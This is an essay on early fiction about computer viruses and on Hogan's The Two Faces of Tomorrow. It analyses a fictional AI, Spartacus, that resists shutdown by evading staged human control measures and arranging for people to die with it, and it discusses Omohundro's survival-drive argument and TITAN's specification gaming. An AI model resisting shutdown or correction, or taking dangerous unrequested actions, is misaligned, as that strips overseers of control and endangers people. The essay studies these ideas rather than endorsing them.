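Gregory Benford has the best claim to have first put a computer virus into print. In his story "The Scarred Man", two employees of a computer company hide a program in one of its machines, and the program dials numbers at random until it finds another computer of the same type. It then copies itself to that computer and takes a few seconds at a time from other people's jobs. The two men resign and charge enormous fees to cure the slow computers. They call the program VIRUS and the cure VACCINE.

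In the text Benford reposted as *The Scarred Man Returns*, each infected computer makes a call about every twenty minutes, and one of the men calculates that half of the company's North American machines will have the program in five months. If about 8,400 of the ten million seven-digit numbers led to suitable computers, the first machine would need around 1,200 calls, or between two and three weeks, to find a second. The number infected would then double roughly every 12 days and reach half of the 8,400 in five months, so the estimate is quite reasonable.

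Benford's story appeared in the May 1970 issue of *Venture*, and Bill Mullins (2019), in *Antedating "virus" of the computer type*, quotes the line that names VIRUS, with its page numbers. Spafford doesn't mention Benford and credits Gerrold's stories about the G.O.D. machine with the first published use of the word, as far as he knew. One of those stories, "The God Machine", came out in *Galaxy* that same month, according to Author Wars. If VIRUS is in it, the two stories tie for first use. Mullins reports that the *Oxford English Dictionary* cites only Gerrold's 1972 novel, but this proves little about whether his magazine story used the word, since the dictionary had missed Benford's story too.

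Even the 1972 date for the VIRUS passage is in some doubt. Tim May (1994), in *Brunner vs. Gerrold on "worms" and "viruses"*, recalled reading that Gerrold and his publisher had cut it from the first printing and restored it later, when worms had become fashionable. May warned that his memory might be faulty, and the dictionary's date counts against it. A character in the novel mentions a science fiction writer who once wrote a story about VIRUS, which may well be a reference to Benford.

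Neither author necessarily invented the idea. Gerrold says in his preface that a programmer told it to him as a joke in late summer 1968. Benford says in *Future Tense* that he wrote a real self-copying program in 1969 at the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, and sent it over the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. Both men were remembering events from decades earlier. The ARPANET had only four sites at the end of 1969 and Livermore wasn't one of them, so Benford probably has either the year or the network wrong.

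The evidence for Creeper is better. According to Generalist Academy's *Creeper vs. reaper* (2019), Bob Thomas wrote it in 1971 to move between computers on the ARPANET, inspired by John von Neumann's work on self-replicating machines. It was harmless and printed a message daring people to catch it. Somebody soon wrote a second program, Reaper, to erase it. Creeper came after Benford's story and before Gerrold's novel.

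The other word, "worm", comes from John Brunner's novel *The Shockwave Rider* (1975). Its hero, Nick Haflinger, has fled a government training programme and releases "tapeworms" into the national computer network, including one that publishes the government's secrets. Researchers at Xerox's laboratory in Palo Alto later built programs that travelled between computers to do useful work, and in 1982 they credited Brunner with the name. According to *The conquering worm*, they also applied it to Creeper, eleven years after that program appeared. Fred Cohen, a researcher at the University of Southern California, formally defined "virus". He dated his own first virus to November 1983 and credited his adviser, Leonard Adleman, with the term.

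Programs that spread by telephone had appeared in fiction at least seven years before Ryan published *The Adolescence of P-1* in 1977. Ryan added the idea that the spreading program could itself be the mind. HARLIE, by contrast, can send programs to other computers but stays in the laboratory, where Elzer can reach it.

### Why P-1 is closer to a worm

Spafford defines a worm as a program that runs by itself and sends complete working copies of itself to other machines, and a virus as one that adds itself to another program and does nothing until someone runs that program. By this test P-1 is a worm, because it finds its own way along the lines and starts working when it arrives. Larry Sheldon (2015), in *Fiction->History*, also considers P-1 a worm and puts it in the same class as the one Robert Morris released on the internet in November 1988. The VIRUS programs of Benford and Gerrold mostly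 behave like worms too, despite their name.

P-1 resembles a virus in one way. Spafford's definition of a virus covers code that adds itself to an operating system, and P-1 takes over the supervisor of every mainframe it enters. But it does this to control a machine it has already entered, and it doesn't rely on people passing infected programs around to spread.

The 1988 worm also shows how much P-1 gained from Burgess's instruction to take only the storage a host could spare. Morris's worm infected the same computers repeatedly, until some were too busy running copies of it to do anything else. Users noticed within hours, and by early the next morning programmers at Berkeley and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had captured copies and were analyzing them.

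## The Two Faces of Tomorrow and its planned test of a survival drive

HARLIE's directors vote to keep it running, so nobody finds out whether they could still have switched it off. In James P. Hogan's *The Two Faces of Tomorrow*, an accident on the moon leads scientists to build a computer to test whether they could switch it off.

### Removing a ridge in 21 minutes

In 2028, a survey team on the moon wants to remove a small ridge a few hundred feet away. The team gives the job top priority and assigns it to TITAN, a computer network that covers the earth and the moon. The surveyors expect a rocket to bring earth-moving equipment in a few days, but TITAN estimates that the job will take 21 minutes. Explosions then shake the area and the ridge disappears on schedule, as Donald Byrd tells it in *BYTE*.

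A giant launcher called a mass driver, more than a thousand miles away, was sending a 60-pound load of ore into orbit every two seconds to build space stations. TITAN dropped the ore on the ridge instead. A 60-pound load travelling at one mile per second has about as much energy (35 megajoules) as 8 kilograms of TNT, so a minute's worth of ore equals about a quarter of a tonne of TNT. At that speed the ore takes nearly 17 minutes to travel a thousand miles, which would account for most of TITAN's estimate.

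This is specification gaming, although TITAN isn't deliberately exploiting a gap in the request. The request covered the ridge and the urgency but not the safety of people nearby, because any human contractor would have thought of that. Unlike Colossus, which can debate the purpose of its orders, TITAN can't recognize that its orders have one.

### Hector fries an egg

About a year before the accident, TITAN had acquired some limited intelligence through a set of programs called HESPER. The people in charge want to remove HESPER. The alternative is to add more intelligence, including common sense, and Raymond Dyer's group is working on a program, FISE, that might supply it. FISE practises in a simulated house where a man named Hector lives with his dog.

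While making breakfast, Hector puts an egg in the frying pan with its shell on, and FISE explains that somebody told it not to break eggs. Ron, one of Dyer's programmers, says that it's all right to break an egg if you want to fry it. Hector then crushes the egg in his fist and lets the mess drip into the pan. Dyer describes FISE's answers as "totally rational solutions but no commonsense constraints".

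Both of the rules FISE received are sensible. People know when "don't break eggs" stops applying and that "break the egg" doesn't mean "by any method", but nobody had told FISE either. Ron can add a rule about fists, but Hector will presumably mishandle the egg in some other way. Similarly, the surveyors on the moon could have told TITAN not to bombard them only if they had foreseen that it might.

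Marvin Minsky, who directed the artificial intelligence laboratory at MIT, helped Hogan with this part of the book. Hogan also knew computers from his own career. He told Truesdale (1993), in *Classic James P. Hogan Interview*, that he had sold computer systems to physicists, chemists and other scientists for the Digital Equipment Corporation. In Grossberg's *The Hogan interview, part 2*, he complained that much science fiction turned scientists into caricatures. SF Encyclopedia's *Hogan, James P* credits him with a hard-edged sense of how scientists think but calls him awkward as a stylist and creator of character. Readers of this novel are similarly divided. Byrd recommends its first hundred pages as a painless introduction to AI, while a reviewer in LibraryThing's *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* complains that Dyer doesn't even think of his experiment until page 106.

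### Dyer's argument

Dyer sees a danger in making TITAN cleverer. If an improved TITAN came to want to preserve itself, it would reason well enough to find effective ways of doing so, and it would find them quickly because it would learn at the speed of a computer. It might then take things around it for threats, rightly or wrongly, and the rational response would be to experiment on each one until something worked. If one of the supposed threats turned out to be people, or something people depend on, "we could have real problems".

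This could happen without TITAN disliking people or even knowing that they exist. If it found that its power failed less often when it kept the doors of a substation locked, it would keep them locked, possibly with a maintenance crew inside. SFBook's *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* (1999) summarises the premise as self-awareness leading to a survival instinct, which leads to removing threats such as humans. Dyer's version is better because it doesn't need self-awareness, since a machine can learn which events stop it from working without any idea of itself.

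In a chapter on the publisher Baen's website, Dyer proposes an experiment, and a man named Hoestler questions why TITAN would want to preserve itself. He says they might wait years for a survival drive to appear, and if it never did, that wouldn't prove that TITAN could never develop one. Dyer replies that they can build the drive in and see what the machine does with it. This makes the experiment possible, but it doesn't show whether TITAN would develop such a drive on its own.

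The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro offered an answer in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that a sufficiently advanced machine would try to protect itself whatever its goal, because it can't achieve much once it's switched off. His example was a robot whose only goal is to play chess. Without special precautions, he wrote, it would resist being turned off and try to break into other machines and copy itself. Ryan's P-1 breaks into other machines and copies itself in its search for storage.

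Omohundro's reasoning applies easily to TITAN. Suppose its only goal is to clear ridges, it can clear 100 next year, and there is a 10 percent chance that somebody will switch it off before it starts. On average, the risk reduces the number it clears by 10. Any precaution that removes the risk is worth taking if it uses up less than 10 ridges' worth of work, even though TITAN places no value on its own existence.

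The argument doesn't cover every machine. For it to apply to TITAN, the computer would have to plan ahead, know about the off switch, and have a lasting goal. If its goal is only to clear one ridge, it has a reason to stay on for only 21 minutes. Omohundro also allowed that designers might counteract the drives he described. In his account, the survival drive is instrumental, so a machine would let people switch it off if that served its goal better. Dyer's team gives its experimental computer survival as a final goal, so the computer wouldn't let people switch it off for the sake of another goal.

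### Making a computer worry

The team installs the computer, Spartacus, on Janus, a giant space station, so that it won't be running the earth if it wins. The scientists want to know whether Spartacus can make what the novel calls an "unpullable plug".

They could defeat Spartacus at once by switching it off, because at the start it doesn't know that anyone can do this. It can learn from being switched off only if they switch it on again. So they plan to cut the power to important parts of the machine and restore it, over and over. They program Spartacus to find each interruption a little more uncomfortable, until it starts trying things to make the discomfort stop, "like a dog with an itch".

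Baen also has the chapter in which Frank Wescott, a programmer who thinks the project is a waste of money, learns what tools Spartacus will have. An engineer shows him a machine that makes small metal parts and invites him to stop it. Wescott pulls out circuits, cables and finally the main motor, but each time small flying or rolling drones repair the damage. When he cuts the data line in the wall with an axe, they lay a new one. He succeeds only by disabling the computer that directs the repairs. That wouldn't work against a large network, where any of thousands of other computers could take over, just as P-1 didn't depend on any single mainframe.

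In another of the chapters from Baen, before the team leaves for Janus, Melvin Krantz, one of the project's leaders, explains the plan of attack to a group of officers. The targets are the few main processors that coordinate everything else. If people can shut these down, Spartacus will be harmless, like a sleeping person whose heart still beats. They will first try to cut the processors' power electronically. Dyer expects Spartacus to win this round easily, because it can try new routes for the current billions of times faster than anyone can block them.

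They will then open a hand-operated switch at each processor's only power supply. Spartacus can't restore the power by rerouting anything. It would have to send drones to build a bypass, which would mean it had worked out that the trouble came from a particular place outside itself. People would tear the bypass out. If Spartacus only built another, the experiment would end with a human victory, since a few thousand people can wreck a system faster than drones can repair it.

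Krantz takes more seriously the chance that Spartacus will reason one step further. Its drones have to reach a place to repair it, so Spartacus might infer that whatever keeps damaging the place probably has to reach it too, and start blocking the way. If it does, the humans can use specially built destroyer drones and ordinary weapons. As a last resort, they can switch off all the solar power Spartacus uses, while a separate fusion plant keeps the air and emergency services running.

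All of these measures have equivalents that could work on Earth, so the result of the test depends on whether they stop Spartacus. If they fail, the scientists will have to accept that nobody can safely upgrade TITAN, and their only remaining task will be to save the people on Janus. Ships waiting nearby will fire missiles at the station's solar receivers, and will do so automatically if they lose contact. If this fails too, everyone will evacuate.

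The plan is careful and, unlike most, defines in advance what would count as losing. One weakness, which the officers don't bring up, is that the early rounds also train Spartacus. Each attack that stops short of the final switch gives it practice and reveals more about its attackers, so the Spartacus that the scientists may have to switch off in the last round will be much more dangerous than the one they started with. A system on earth would get no such training unless its operators kept provoking it. But the scientists can't skip the early rounds, because they would learn nothing about a machine that had learned to defend itself by testing one that hadn't.

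### How Spartacus wins, and why it stops

Spartacus survives the early rounds of the test. In Yukinobu Hoshino's manga version, according to Key Collector Comics' *The Two Faces of Tomorrow #4*, it finds new paths for its power as fast as Dyer can close them, and sends drones when he physically disconnects the system. According to Dark Horse's *The Two Faces of Tomorrow #11 (of 13)*, it cuts off communication between the humans and puts up a barrier around its systems.

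The last switch also fails, so the humans have lost by Krantz's rules. Byrd reports that Spartacus arranges for the humans to die with it if they knock out its power source. The separate fusion plant was meant to prevent this by letting them shut down the computer while life support kept running.

The fighting then damages Janus so badly that both sides will die unless they work together. In Dark Horse's *The Two Faces of Tomorrow #12 (of 13)*, the station is about to split in two, and Dyer has 28 minutes to get Spartacus to cooperate before the government's nuclear weapon goes off. Krantz had left this last resort out of his briefing. According to one LibraryThing review, Spartacus comes to see humans as fellow intelligences, which delays the explosion and leads to an even brighter future for everyone.

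Byrd calls this a deus ex machina "in more ways than one". The LibraryThing reviewer thinks Hogan prepares for it early, when Hector protects his dog. Another reader there finds the ending logical but doesn't believe a career soldier would accept the scientists' theories at such a moment.

Hogan partly justifies the ending. Spartacus learns first about faults in its own circuits, then about places outside them, and then about whatever keeps causing the faults, so discovering that the causes have minds is a natural next step. It's much less clear why Spartacus should care what happens to those minds. Colossus knew that people were intelligent and still took over their world. A survival drive would make Spartacus cooperate while the station was breaking up, since it would otherwise die too, but it would no longer have that reason once the repairs were finished.

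The scientists wanted to know whether people could always switch such a machine off, and they found that they couldn't. The happy ending also shifts the focus from that question to whether the machine can be trusted. Spartacus's change of heart may be a good reason to trust Spartacus, but it doesn't make TITAN any easier to switch off.

### Byrd compares Spartacus with P-1

Byrd thought these two novels gave the best framework for discussing intelligent computers in science fiction, and he summed up their differences in a table. This version leaves out his row on the authors' careers.

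| | Spartacus | P-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Year of setting | 2028 | 1974 |
| Programmer | A team of AI experts | A 21-year-old student |
| Knowledge of the world | Limited, and taught by humans | Enormous, and self-taught |
| English | Apparently none | Like a native speaker's |
| Independence | Its program can reverse its original priorities, and does so in 20 hours | It overrides its program in 48 hours |

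Byrd found Spartacus believable but not P-1, because P-1 starts with much less and ends up knowing much more. His example of realistic progress was SHRDLU, Terry Winograd's program that could discuss and rearrange imaginary blocks on a table, and he took FISE to be its descendant. The last row also favours Hogan, who traces Spartacus's independence to the way its program orders priorities.

Byrd didn't blame P-1's hardware. He estimated that its 20,195 computers gave it about 250 times the memory and speed of the CYBER 205, the largest computer then in existence, and said that a factor of 25 or 2,500 wouldn't change his argument. He thought that brute force was no way to achieve intelligence, and used chess to explain why. A computer could in theory play perfectly by following every possible game to its end, but there are at least 10<sup>120</sup> possibilities, and the CYBER 205 would need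 10<sup>105</sup> years to check them. A machine 250 times faster would still need 4 × 10<sup>102</sup> years.

Byrd was just as firm that P-1 couldn't learn to understand what it read. It could recognise the words in a newspaper and look them up in a dictionary, but this would bring it no closer to knowing what they meant, as the people who wrote early translation programs had discovered. If it had known English as well as a third-grader, it might have worked its way up through children's books, but Byrd thought it couldn't reach even that level, with or without a teacher.

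### Could P-1 have learned English by reading?

Language models have since proved him wrong about reading. A language model learns most of its English by predicting the next word in an enormous quantity of text, without anyone explaining what the words mean. Developers then train it further on people's examples and ratings. It reads well beyond a third-grade level, since it can summarise a newspaper article, answer questions about it and argue with its conclusions. Byrd's dictionary was the wrong comparison because a program can learn a great deal about a word from the millions of sentences that contain it.

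His chess argument is right about perfect play but proves little about intelligence. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 by examining about 200 million positions a second, though its search stopped far short of the end of the game. Language models also owe much of their ability to a huge increase in computing power, which can help a great deal when a program has a good way of learning.

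P-1 doesn't have nearly enough computing power to train a small language model. Training one with a billion adjustable numbers on 20 billion words, at about six operations per number for each word, would take 1.2 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations. The CYBER 205 could do at most about 400 million a second, so P-1, by Byrd's estimate, could do 100 billion. At that rate, the training would take 38 years. P-1 has a little over two, and it's supposed to use only the computing power its hosts can spare.

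P-1 would also run short of text. If each of its three daily newspapers contained 100,000 words, two years of reading would give it about 220 million words, roughly a ninetieth of what this small model needs. Its parts could also exchange data only very slowly. A telephone line carrying 9,600 bits a second, which was fast for the 1970s, would take four minutes to send the contents of P-1's share of one average computer. Storage would be its smallest problem, since the finished model could fit into about 2,000 of its 5,805 megabytes.

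Byrd's objection to Burgess's method also still holds. The matchboxes work for tic-tac-toe, but Ryan never meaningfully explains how the program gets from there to conversation. P-1 could learn about supervisors by winning and losing at breaking into computers, but that wouldn't teach it about Shakespeare. Burgess didn't write the separate game it would need, one that rewarded it for predicting text.

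Byrd suggested repairing the novel by moving it to the 1990s, replacing the IBM 360s with 390s and making Burgess a genius. IBM did release a System/390 in 1990, and the newer computers would have helped more than he realised. Spartacus is now the machine that looks old-fashioned, because it is clever enough to defeat an army but apparently can't read a sentence.

Byrd considered *When HARLIE Was One* worse than Ryan's book, if anything. Gerrold explains HARLIE's intelligence with special hardware called "judgment circuits". Byrd objected that software can do anything hardware can, and that nobody can isolate judgment in a single component anyway. He borrowed an example from Douglas Hofstadter, who had heard two programmers say that their computer slowed down badly once about 35 people were using it. Hofstadter joked that they should find where the system stored the number 35 and change it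 to 60. There was no such place, because the limit came from the way the whole system worked. Byrd thought that judgment and creativity also arose from the workings of a whole system, which counts against the routine generator that supplies P-1's "creativity" as well.
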